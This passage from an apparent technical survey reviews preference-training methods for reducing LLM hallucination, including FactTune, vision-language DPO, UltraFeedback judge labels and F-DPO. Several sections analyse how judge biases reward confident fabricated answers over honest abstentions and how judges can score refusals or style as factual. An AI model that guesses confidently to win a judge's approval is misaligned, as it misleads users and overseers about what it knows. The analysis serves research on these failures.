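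To fix this, they add pairs about single facts. They split the biographies into individual claims and ask the model several times whether each claim is true or false. They discard claims that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and for the rest they pair a correct verdict with an incorrect one. This directs training towards facts that the model has partly learned, and it resembles the rewording test that Kim and colleagues use to find accessible knowledge.

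Adding 2,063 such pairs raised the average score across the ten combinations of model and method by about 4 points over training on biographies alone. The results for Llama-3 varied widely. CPO ended above the untrained model, but DPO remained two points below it. With both methods, the gain on open-ended requests almost disappeared.

Much of the improvement came from false-premise questions, possibly because the new pairs train the model to say "false" when it sees a false statement. A control experiment supports this explanation. Yuan and colleagues replaced the true-or-false pairs with ordinary trivia questions about the same people, again choosing ones that the model answered inconsistently. DPO then did well on short answers but scored only 50.2% on false premises, lower than without any added pairs. Each kind of pair seems to help mainly with the task it resembles. When the researchers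 increased the number of biography pairs for Llama-2, the score on short answers fell sharply.

Results from the other methods suggest that a wider range of training prompts helps. Lin and colleagues trained on varied instructions and improved the model's answers on FAVA by 6 points. Gu and colleagues kept the number of questions the same and scored 69.0% with one question on each of 2,682 topics, against 65.0% with three on each of 894. But neither team tested false premises, where the damage was greatest.

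### Why the model should write both answers

All of these methods train the model mainly on answers it wrote itself. Having an expert write the chosen answer often disappoints, even though the model's best attempt may still contain errors. One explanation comes from research on vision-language models, which answer questions about images and hallucinate when they describe objects that aren't in the picture.

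In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) sort earlier attempts into three groups. In the first, researchers use a correct description as the chosen answer and add errors to a copy to make the rejected one. This penalises errors the model might never make. In the second, a person or a stronger model corrects the trained model's own description, so the rejected answer contains errors the model actually made, but the chosen one may be text the model would never write. In the third, the model writes both answers and a better model ranks them. This avoids both problems, but an error that appears in both answers goes uncorrected.

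Yang and colleagues base their argument against unfamiliar chosen answers on the KL penalty, which becomes enormous if the trained model gives a substantial probability to an answer whose probability under the reference model is close to zero. They conclude that training can "never" teach the model such an answer.

A language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty is finite. But the formula for the best model under the RLHF objective leads to much the same conclusion. With $\beta=0.1$, if one answer's reward is 1 higher than all the others', its probability relative to theirs grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer that started at a probability of one in $10^{20}$ would end at about two in $10^{16}$, still too unlikely to appear in practice.

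DPO's updates also shrink too early. Suppose early training raises the chosen answer's probability from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-20}$ and leaves the rejected answer's probability unchanged. The log-ratio for the chosen answer is then 46, and with $\beta=0.1$ the update's weight falls from its starting value of 0.5 to about 0.01. The loss on this pair is now close to zero, even though the model would still almost never write the chosen answer.

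Yang and colleagues solve this by making the corrected answers more probable under the model before DPO begins. The model describes an image, and GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. They then fine-tune the model on the corrected descriptions and on reference descriptions, and use the result as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. Their loss also includes terms that keep the chosen answer's probability from falling and push the model to use the image.

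They used 4,800 training examples and tested on AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with labelled objects. The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that contained a hallucination, and the share of the labelled objects that the descriptions mentioned.

| Training | Hallucination rate | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% |
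| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% |

The combination's hallucination rate was half that of either stage alone. It also beat the 16.2% that RLAIF-V, an earlier method in which the model writes both answers, reached with 16,000 examples. On another benchmark, MMHal-Bench, RLAIF-V hallucinated less (38% against 45%). The trained model mentioned fewer objects than the original and said "yes" less often when asked whether an object was present. Its "yes" answers were right more often, but overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. Yang and colleagues describe this as a slightly conservative strategy. DPO alone lowered coverage of objects just as much, so the extra gain from fine-tuning did not come from mentioning fewer of them.

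The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of familiarity, since the combined method also had more training on correct descriptions. But another measurement supports the explanation. On 200 heavily corrected descriptions, DPO alone hardly changed the average probability of each token, while fine-tuning followed by DPO clearly raised it. HSA-DPO, which trains on corrected answers without the fine-tuning step, is harder to reconcile with the theory. Its hallucination rate on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B was 13.4%, almost as good as the 12.8% of Yang and colleagues' method, although it used 8,000 examples. DPO can evidently learn something from corrected answers, perhaps because a light correction leaves most of the text as the model wrote it.

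In text-only experiments, training a model to prefer answers with unfamiliar information made it less accurate. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2 7B retrieved documents to help it write biographies, and the share of correct claims rose from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model with DPO, using these biographies as the chosen answers and its unaided ones as the rejected answers. When it wrote without documents after this training, only 23.5% of its claims were correct. The share was 41.6% when the model was instead trained on pairs of its own unaided answers, ranked by FActScore.

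Gu and colleagues found the same thing with Llama-3.1. Training on chosen answers written with a reference document reduced the share of true sentences from 49.2% to 39.4%, while the number of sentences more than doubled, from 937 to 2,224. The model seems to have learned to write answers as long as those written with a document, and to have filled the extra length with made-up claims. Pairs written entirely by another model, InternLM2-7B, raised the share of true sentences to 59.4%, but the model's own answers raised it to 77.5%.

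These results suggest a reason that doesn't depend on the KL penalty. If the chosen and rejected answers come from different sources, they differ in length, detail and style as well as truth, and DPO can reduce its loss by learning any of these differences. If they come from the same model and the same prompt, they differ in fewer ways besides the facts. FactTune's fine-tuning stage already gave it some protection, because it made all the sampled answers familiar to the model before DPO started.

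Later work on images has mostly reached the same conclusion. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* also reports that a model's own answers make much better training data. Its method, which adds a classifier to keep hallucinations out of the chosen answers, reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench by 50.8%. *OmniDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends preference training to models that take in video and sound. These models tend to rely on the text and neglect the other inputs, so some of the pairs are designed to strengthen attention to video and sound.

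### Preferences from several imperfect checkers

Fact-checking metrics that take little compute make many mistakes. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, May 2026) combines two of them. One measures how similar the sentences of a summary are in meaning to the source document, and the other estimates whether the document logically implies the summary. Because their scores are on different scales, Ye and colleagues use only each metric's ranking of a pair of summaries, and keep the pair if both rankings agree. This removed 27% to 37% of pairs.

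They also made the two summaries in each pair as similar as possible. For many pairs they used the two most probable summaries from the model's search, which often differed by only a few words. This is a stricter version of the same-source principle, because when two summaries differ only in one name or number, DPO can learn little else from them.

They tested the method on news articles (XSum) and Reddit posts (TL;DR), using a third automatic metric, AlignScore, which estimates how consistent a summary is with its source. On news, BART, a small model from before the chatbot era, improved from 61.9 to 86.6. Newer models had less room to improve: Llama-3.2-3B went from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model from 82.5 to 83.2. On Reddit posts, training on people's overall preferences lowered BART's score from 84.9 to 73.1, while training on the fact-checked pairs raised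 it to 94.2.

Keeping only the pairs on which both checkers agreed raised the consistency score in 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and pair type, and lowered it in the other five. When Llama-3.2 trained on near-identical news summaries, labelling pairs with the similarity metric alone left it slightly less consistent than before training (85.0), and the implication metric alone barely helped (86.5). Using both metrics gave 87.5, and discarding the pairs on which they disagreed gave 88.7. However, two checkers can miss the same errors, and then their agreement on a pair is no evidence that the label is right.

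GPT-4o-mini rated the summaries from before the fact-checked training as better overall in seven of eight comparisons. The reasons it gave were mostly about detail, since the new summaries were more abstract and left out particulars that might have been wrong.

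## UltraFeedback: preferences labelled by a judge model

A fact-checker scores only an answer's accuracy, but a general assistant also has to follow instructions and be useful. Since 2023, many developers of open models have therefore taken their preference labels from a judge model that rates the whole answer. The best-known dataset of this kind is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 rates each answer on four qualities. Two of these are truthfulness and honesty, so one might expect training on the dataset to reduce hallucination.

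### How GPT-4 rated the answers

Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. A copy of the dataset card on Hugging Face lists about 20,900 prompts from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, and 19,900 from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Smaller sources include 2,339 questions from FalseQA, which covers false premises, and 811 from TruthfulQA. Anyone who trains a model on UltraFeedback and then tests it on TruthfulQA has to remove those 811 questions first, or the training data will include test questions. Cui and colleagues checked for overlap with only three chat benchmarks.

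For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. The pool ranged from Pythia-12B, a weak open model, to GPT-4 itself. Each model also received an instruction to follow a principle such as helpfulness or honesty, which made the answers more varied. One honesty instruction was to use words like "probably" when unsure and to say "I don't know" if necessary.

GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers at once, along with a description of what each score meant, and wrote a reason for each score. Truthfulness meant agreement with the prompt and with real-world knowledge. Honesty meant knowing what one does and doesn't know, and expressing uncertainty accordingly. But GPT-4 had only the text, so it could not determine what the answering model represented as true.

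An example on the dataset card shows how the truthfulness and honesty ratings overlap. A user asked for ideas for a family trip to Cairo, and Falcon-40B suggested whitewater rafting on the Nile and diving in the Red Sea. GPT-4 rated the answer 3 for truthfulness because Cairo offers neither activity. It also rated the answer 3 for honesty because it was confident but contained the same mistakes, so the honesty rating mostly counted the factual errors a second time.

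To compare the labels with human judgements, three students judged 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Chance agreement would be 33%. GPT-4 is therefore a fair substitute for a human rater, but human raters also approve of errors, so this agreement does not show that the labels favour true answers. On reasoning problems, where an expert determined which answers were correct, the students' verdicts matched the resulting wins and losses more closely than GPT-4's did.

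### From four ratings to one pair

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the original rule for turning these ratings into a preference pair. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and one of the other three is picked at random as the rejected one. The score could be either the average of GPT-4's four ratings or an overall mark from 1 to 10, which GPT-4 gave in a separate step when it critiqued each answer individually. Zephyr's developers used the overall mark to train their early open chatbot with DPO.

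Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found a fault in those marks. Its staff sorted the chosen answers by mark, read some of them, and found very negative critiques of answers marked 10. They narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. When they used the average of the four ratings instead, the chosen answer changed for about half of the prompts.

The fault can't explain most of that change, since 2,000 faulty scores could affect at most about 3% of the prompts. GPT-4's two scoring methods very often ranked the same answers differently or produced ties, so about half of the chosen answers depended on which score a developer used.

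Argilla trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Notus with DPO on the new pairs, and it beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers. Hong and colleagues also trained their main ORPO models on UltraFeedback. A judge's approval is weak evidence about hallucination, but Cui and colleagues also tested factual accuracy in their own experiment. They trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and other preference data, then used it to train UltraLM-13B with PPO. The model's average win rate on three chat benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, while its accuracy rose only from 50.8% to 52.5% on TriviaQA and from 19.4% to 22.1% on Natural Questions. Bhaskar and colleagues saw the same pattern with GRPO.

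### How far the ratings move together

Averaging the ratings hides answers that are helpful but false, so it matters how common those are. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, gives correlations for a newer version of the data, in which the large open model Qwen3-235B rated 30 models' answers to 60,829 prompts. The four ratings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 with one another, partly because an easy prompt or a strong model raises all four. With both effects removed, the correlations were still 0.64 to 0.75. GPT-4's original ratings may correlate differently.

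The lowest of these correlations involving helpfulness is 0.644, with truthfulness. Even at that correlation, if the ratings followed a normal distribution, the more helpful of two answers would be the less truthful one about 28% of the time ($\arccos(0.644)/\pi$). For helpfulness and honesty, which have a correlation of 0.710, the figure would be 25%. Conflicts would be rarer in pairs with a large gap in overall quality.

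The judge may also create part of the correlation. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) found that judges' scores for supposedly separate qualities depended on one another across nine models and four tasks. Removing irrelevant evidence from a judge's written reasoning reduced this dependence.

Other scorers often disagree with the final labels. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 of UltraFeedback's pairs. Two general-purpose reward models scored the chosen answer higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of cases, but a scorer trained on safety data did so in 45.2%. Roughly a quarter of the labels would be reversed under a different general-purpose scorer, though the experiment does not show which scorer is right.

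### What has replaced it

Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, were trained on preference pairs that needed no judge. In this method, called delta learning, a large and a small model from the same family answer each prompt, and the larger model's answer always counts as chosen. The idea is that the gap in quality within a pair matters more than how good either answer is. This removes the judge's biases, but if the small model answers that it doesn't know and the large one fabricates an answer, the fabrication counts as chosen.

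Melikidze and colleagues still used a judge model but had it compare fewer answers. Their system predicts the quality of answers from 30 models, estimates how uncertain those predictions are, and selects only two answers that probably differ a lot in quality for the judge to compare. It matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

Apertus 1.5 shows how the recipe had changed by October 2026. For the 70-billion-parameter version, 24 models wrote answers, and Qwen3-235B rated them on UltraFeedback's four qualities. Each of the 245,898 pairs consisted of the answers with the highest and lowest average ratings. In a second stage, which used online DPO, the model itself wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, picked the best and worst by helpfulness alone.

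The developers justified using one rating by citing the high correlations between the ratings. Helpfulness and truthfulness did about equally well on three tests of judges, but the developers chose helpfulness because truthfulness was the least correlated with the other ratings. That is a reasonable way to pick a stand-in for the average, but it is a poor way to pick a rating for reducing hallucination because it discards the one that adds the most information beyond helpfulness.

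Online DPO raised an intermediate 8-billion-parameter model's score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 49.5% to 59.1%. The gain is large, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether a model would answer "I don't know" to an open-ended question it can't answer correctly.

### Missing knowledge and a penalty for doubt

A judge can penalise a false claim only if it recognises the claim as false. JudgeBench tests this with pairs of answers to difficult questions, one right and one wrong. Apertus 1.5's developers found that, on the benchmark's knowledge questions, Qwen3-235B preferred the right answer 73.4% of the time when rating helpfulness and 71.4% when rating truthfulness, so asking it to judge truthfulness did not make up for the knowledge it lacked. The newer Qwen3.6-27B reached 80.5%, but still got about one pair in five wrong.

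Judges also mark answers down for sounding unsure. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested judges, including GPT-4o, on answers with phrases that signal confidence or doubt. All the judges were biased against such phrases, especially those that express doubt.

UltraFeedback's honesty scale itself penalises expressions of uncertainty, though more mildly. "I don't know" earns 3 out of 5, the same as a confident answer with small mistakes, and a correct but hesitant answer earns 4. A confident answer that is entirely wrong earns 1, so abstaining still scores higher than an obvious fabrication. Including the other ratings can put the fabrication ahead. The table gives invented but plausible ratings for three replies to a question about an obscure poet's year of birth.

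| Reply | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Wrong year, judge notices | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Wrong year, judge does not notice | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |

The judge model will score an abstention above a guess only if it detects that the guess is wrong. If it misses 70% of wrong years, it will score the guess higher 70% of the time, even when every guess is wrong. If helpfulness were the only rating, abstaining would at best tie with guessing.

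### Length, style and family resemblance

When GPT-4 detects no error in an answer, other features decide the score. In an UltraFeedback example about when to take vitamin D, GPT-4 gave its own short answer a 4 for instruction-following because it "could provide more detail", and gave a much longer answer from Llama-2-70B-Chat a 5.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, measured how badly such features can mislead by testing 50 open judge models on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, although their median accuracy on the easy part was 89%. Always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. The adversarial part is designed to mislead judges, so these numbers don't estimate the error rate on ordinary prompts.

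*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked judges for an overall verdict and for scores on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. Across the models compared, the style score correlated perfectly with the overall one. Tests for Apertus 1.5 suggest that changing the question's wording can reduce this bias. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which pits style against substance, Qwen3-235B was right 67.9% of the time when it rated helpfulness and 80.4% when it rated truthfulness.

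A judge model may also favour its own answers or those of related models. This bias is hard to measure because a strong judge's answers may really be better. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore used human ratings of the same answers as a baseline, and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own output too highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) describes a related bias, in which judges favour models trained on data written by the judge itself, by a model descended from it, or by one from the same family.

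Cui and colleagues' results give a small test of whether GPT-4 favours models trained on its ratings, as UltraLM-13B was. On 266 comparisons with other models, UltraLM-13B had a win rate of 67.3% when judged by GPT-4, 64.3% when judged by people, and 76.1% when judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, which is unrelated to GPT-4. These figures show no clear sign of favouritism. But the opponents were older OpenAI models, so a bias towards related models could have helped both sides and cancelled out.

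### The order of the answers

Some judge models are biased toward whichever answer comes first. Cui and colleagues ran SteamSHP, a small reward model that reads two answers together, on the same pairs in both orders. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, it picked the better answer 72.0% of the time when that answer came first and 38.8% when it came second. On Stanford's SHP, a set of forum replies, the figures were 71.8% and 31.4%, which average to barely above chance.

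Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers removes most of this position bias. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests, it raised the judges' mean accuracy over eight benchmarks from 57.7% to 62.5%. On adversarial LLMBar, however, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 45.6%, because the judges' preference for one position had been partly masking their preference for longer answers.

Scoring each answer alone avoids order effects but produces ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt tied in 66.5% of comparisons. In a separate set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% when GPT-5 compared the answers directly. The direct comparisons captured 61.2% of the gain that perfect choices would have made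 over random ones, compared with 21.1% for the separate scores.

### Random and systematic error in training

Part of a judge's error is random. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each answer ten times, and at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score for that answer. These random errors are as likely to favour one answer as the other, so they do far less damage than a systematic error, such as a preference for confident guesses, which repeatedly favours the same kind of answer.

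The DPO loss shows why. Suppose a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ at a rate $q$, and let $h$ be $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. The average loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(h)-(1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(h)\big).$$

Its derivative with respect to $h$ is $\sigma(h)-q$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(h)=q$. At that point, the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ differ from the reference model's by $\text{logit}(q)/\beta$, where $\text{logit}(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The earlier result, that a 56% preference for agreement raises its odds elevenfold, comes from this formula.

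Suppose the judge prefers a confident guess ($a$) to "I don't know" ($b$) 70% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds of guessing rise by 8.47, which multiplies the odds by about 4,800. A model that used to guess 10% of the time would then guess 99.8% of the time.

If a labeller always intends to prefer the abstention but errs at random in 20% of cases, then $q=0.2$ and the odds of guessing *fall* by a factor of about a million. At an error rate of 45%, they still fall by a factor of about 7. Random error weakens the training signal but does not reverse it as long as it affects fewer than half of the labels.

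Real training produces much less than a 4,800-fold change. Developers usually make only a few passes through the data, and Apertus 1.5's developers made only one in each DPO stage. The average push on $h$ is proportional to $q-\sigma(h)$, which starts at only 0.2 in this example and shrinks towards zero as the model approaches the optimum. The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so pairs in which the judge rightly favours an abstention counteract the shift towards guessing. If few pairs compare a guess with an abstention, little of the training concerns that choice. A higher $\beta$ would also limit the change, since at $\beta=0.5$ even the optimum is only a 5.4-fold increase.

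None of this is a reliable safeguard. Most pairs have a single label, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as $h$ grows without limit. A long run on a small dataset can therefore go past the optimum.

### Remedies for labelling errors

The simplest remedy for a judge's missing knowledge is to give it the right answer. UltraFeedback had reference answers for its FLAN and TruthfulQA prompts, about a third of the total. A judge with a reference should notice a wrong year of birth, and in the invented example the abstention would then win by 2.5 to 2.0. For prompts without a reference, the judge can search for evidence, as the Wikipedia checks in FactTune did. Neither remedy removes a penalty for doubt, because a judge that has the answer can still rate "I don't know" as unhelpful.

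Using several judges is common advice. Song (2026) recommends it in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build preference data, along with using judges from unrelated model families, correcting for length and changing the order in which responses are shown. Voting works well against random error. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78.4% of the time.

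Voting amplifies a bias that the judges share, because it removes the noise that was diluting the bias. Suppose each of three judges prefers the confident guess 70% of the time, again independently. The majority then prefers it 78.4% of the time, and at $\beta=0.1$ the optimal increase in the odds of guessing goes from 4,800-fold to about 400,000-fold. Using judges from different model families helps only if their biases differ, but of the 50 judges from 21 families that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested, 72% scored below chance on adversarial LLMBar.

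Human audits can find errors that a judge would never flag. Argilla found the scoring fault by sorting the data and reading it. But an audit has to compare answers to the same prompt, because preference training depends on those comparisons. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. For honesty, a developer could collect 200 pairs that set a wrong guess against an abstention and count how often the judge prefers the guess. If the true rate were 70%, the estimate would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The people who check those pairs need access to the facts, or they will approve the same persuasive errors as the judge.

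Reading a judge's internal signals is the newest of these remedies. Mukherjee and Sitaram used human labels to train probes that predict the better answer from the judges' activations. On adversarial LLMBar, the probes reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the judges' verdicts. Much of that accuracy could come from learning that shorter answers win there, so the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. Accuracy was still 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations evidently contained useful information that their verdicts did not reflect.

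The method helps when a judge is biased toward surface features, but probably not when the judge doesn't know which answer is right. On JudgeBench, the probes scored 54.8%, and the judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders of the answers, scored 54.5%. The probes also had no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time against written criteria, which is close to how Apertus 1.5's developers produced their labels. Because a probe learns from human labels, it will reproduce any preference for confident guesses in those labels.

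## F-DPO: the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the test

A judge that rates whole answers can prefer a well-written false answer to a plainly written true one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) had a judge model check each answer for false statements and used its verdicts to correct the preference labels. They report that this method, factuality-aware DPO (F-DPO), cut one model's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%. But GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and scored the test, so the models may have become more factual or may have learned to write what GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

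### Swapped labels and an added margin

In the paper's example, an annotator prefers a confident sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the bare answer "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would train the model to favour the Sydney answer. F-DPO gives every answer a label $h$, which is 0 if the judge rates it factual and 1 if not. It swaps the two answers when the chosen one has $h_w=1$ and the rejected one has $h_l=0$.

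F-DPO also changes the loss for pairs that differ in factuality. Let $m$ be the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. The new loss subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from $m$ on those pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big],\qquad \Delta h=h_l-h_w.$$

After the swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual. Otherwise it is 0, and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

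The pairs came from a public collection for training reward models, described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). About 73% of its 82,000 pairs come from a synthetic source called Magpie. Half of the Magpie pairs are maths problems, and only 13% ask for information. Another 6,709 pairs use adversarial safety prompts, and the chosen answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal.

GPT-4o-mini labelled both answers in each pair. To get more hallucinated answers, Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. They then balanced the mixture, which left 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them only the chosen answer is factual, in 15,000 both answers are, and in 10,000 neither is.

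### What a margin of 100 does

Under ordinary DPO, a pair's weight in the update shrinks as the model learns to rank its two answers correctly. When the two answers differ in factuality, F-DPO changes this weight to $\sigma(\beta(\lambda-m))$. The main results use $\lambda=100$. Chaduvula and colleagues do not report $\beta$, so the table shows the weights at $\beta=0.1$, the default that Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation gives for the training library they used.

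| Margin $m$ reached so far | DPO | F-DPO, $\lambda=10$ | F-DPO, $\lambda=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.9997 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |

At a margin of 50, a pair has almost no influence under ordinary DPO but keeps nearly its full weight with $\lambda=100$. The weight falls to half only when the chosen answer's probability has grown by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $3\times10^{43}$, relative to the rejected answer's. Until then the loss is close to a straight line, so the model gets almost the same push from a pair it already ranks correctly as from one it ranks wrongly.

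A margin of 100 is less extreme than it looks when answers are long. Liu and colleagues report an average answer length of 527 tokens. If each token in a 500-token chosen answer becomes 10% more probable, and each token in a rejected answer of the same length becomes 10% less probable, the margin is about 100. That margin is harder to reach when the rejected answer is a copy of the chosen one with a few errors added, because most of it has to come from the few words that differ.

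The margin mainly changes which pairs dominate training. At the start, the 20,000 pairs that differ in factuality have 62% of the total weight, compared with 44% under ordinary DPO. If every pair then reached a margin of 20, the share held by those 20,000 would be 87%. A pair's weight can't exceed 1, which explains why Chaduvula and colleagues saw diminishing returns from very large values of $\lambda$.

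This change is risky, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without DPO's shrinking weight. The F-DPO models did not visibly degenerate, possibly because the training was gentle. The researchers trained a small set of added parameters with a learning rate of $1.8\times10^{-6}$, lower than the roughly $10^{-5}$ that Hugging Face suggests for this kind of training. The same margin might do more damage at a higher rate.

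### Results for seven models

The table gives hallucination rates as percentages. The first three columns of results are for prompts held out from the same data as the training pairs. The last three are for AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts. The same judge scored the responses to both sets.

| Model | Before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
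| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Average | 22.0 | 22.1 | 11.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |

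On the held-out prompts, ordinary DPO raised the rate in five models and lowered it in two, and the average hardly changed. All these rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests there were 500 test prompts. Gemma-2-9B's increase would then be ten answers, which could easily be chance. The increases for Qwen2-7B (91 answers to 119) and Gemma-2-2B (49 to 71) and the decrease for Qwen3-8B (212 to 151) are harder to dismiss as chance.

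Chaduvula and colleagues blame the increases on preference labels that reward fluency and confidence, but their own data preparation may have contributed. They balanced the kinds of pairs before swapping any labels, so the number of pairs with a hallucinated answer marked as preferred depended on their sampling rather than on how common such pairs are in the original data. They do not report how many pairs they swapped. If the ordinary DPO models trained on a larger share of these pairs than the original data contains, the baseline would look worse than DPO trained on the original data.

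F-DPO had a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven models and than the starting model in six. The exception is Gemma-2-2B, whose rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%, although the abstract describes the improvement over the base models as consistent. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the gap between F-DPO and DPO, at least for Llama-3.2-1B. Over three runs with different random seeds, that model averaged 29.2% with F-DPO and 41.3% with DPO, with standard errors below one percentage point.

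### Swapping without the margin

F-DPO swaps mislabelled pairs and adds a margin, and Chaduvula and colleagues also tested each change alone. For Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary DPO gave a hallucination rate of 8.0%. Swapping alone lowered it to 3.6%, the margin alone to 3.2%, and both together to 0.8%. The researchers call the margin the primary signal, but on this model the two changes differ by only two answers out of 500. For Gemma-2-9B, swapping alone gave 6.4%, slightly lower than the full method's 6.8%.

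Correcting the labels therefore brings much of the benefit without any new loss function, which fits Lambert's emphasis on data.

In another experiment, Chaduvula and colleagues removed the 10,000 pairs in which both answers were hallucinated. Such pairs could do harm, because DPO still raises the probability of one of the two answers. They conclude that keeping the pairs gives better results, citing Qwen2.5-14B, which had a hallucination rate of 0.8% with them and 2.4% without. But Qwen2-7B did better without them (6.2% against 8.2%), and four of the five models tested had a higher average factuality score without them. Repeating the full method on Qwen2.5-14B in a test of dataset size gave 1.2% instead of 0.8%, so differences of a few answers do not mean much.

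### What GPT-4o-mini counted as a hallucination

The prompts for labelling and testing set very different standards. When labelling the training pairs, GPT-4o-mini had to be "extremely strict" and flag any answer that was vague, unverifiable or incomplete, as well as any with a factual error. An honest "I don't know" leaves out critical facts, so it would probably count as hallucinated. F-DPO would then train the model to prefer an invented answer that GPT-4o-mini had failed to flag over the honest one, with a weight close to 1.

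For the test, the judge instead rates how "factually reasonable" an answer is from 0 to 10, under a prompt with an instruction not to be harsh. Only scores below 5 count as hallucinations. On the published scale, a 6 or 7 means an answer is generally factual but has some issues, so a biography with one made-up award could pass. Qwen2.5-14B's rate of 0.8% is therefore the share of its answers that scored below 5, not the share that contain a false claim.

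GPT-4o-mini also let harmlessness affect its factuality scores. One test prompt asks for a character who explains how to break an agency's encryption. The DPO model complied and scored 1.0 for factuality because its answer promoted "illegal and unethical actions". The F-DPO model declined and scored 9.0. Chaduvula and colleagues present this as evidence that factuality and safety go together, but a refusal contains few factual claims to check. If the test had the same mix of prompts as the Skywork collection, about 41 of the 500 would be adversarial safety prompts. Qwen2.5-14B had 36 fewer failures with F-DPO than with DPO, so refusals could in principle account for most of that gain. They can't account for Qwen3-8B's improvement of 170 answers over its starting point.

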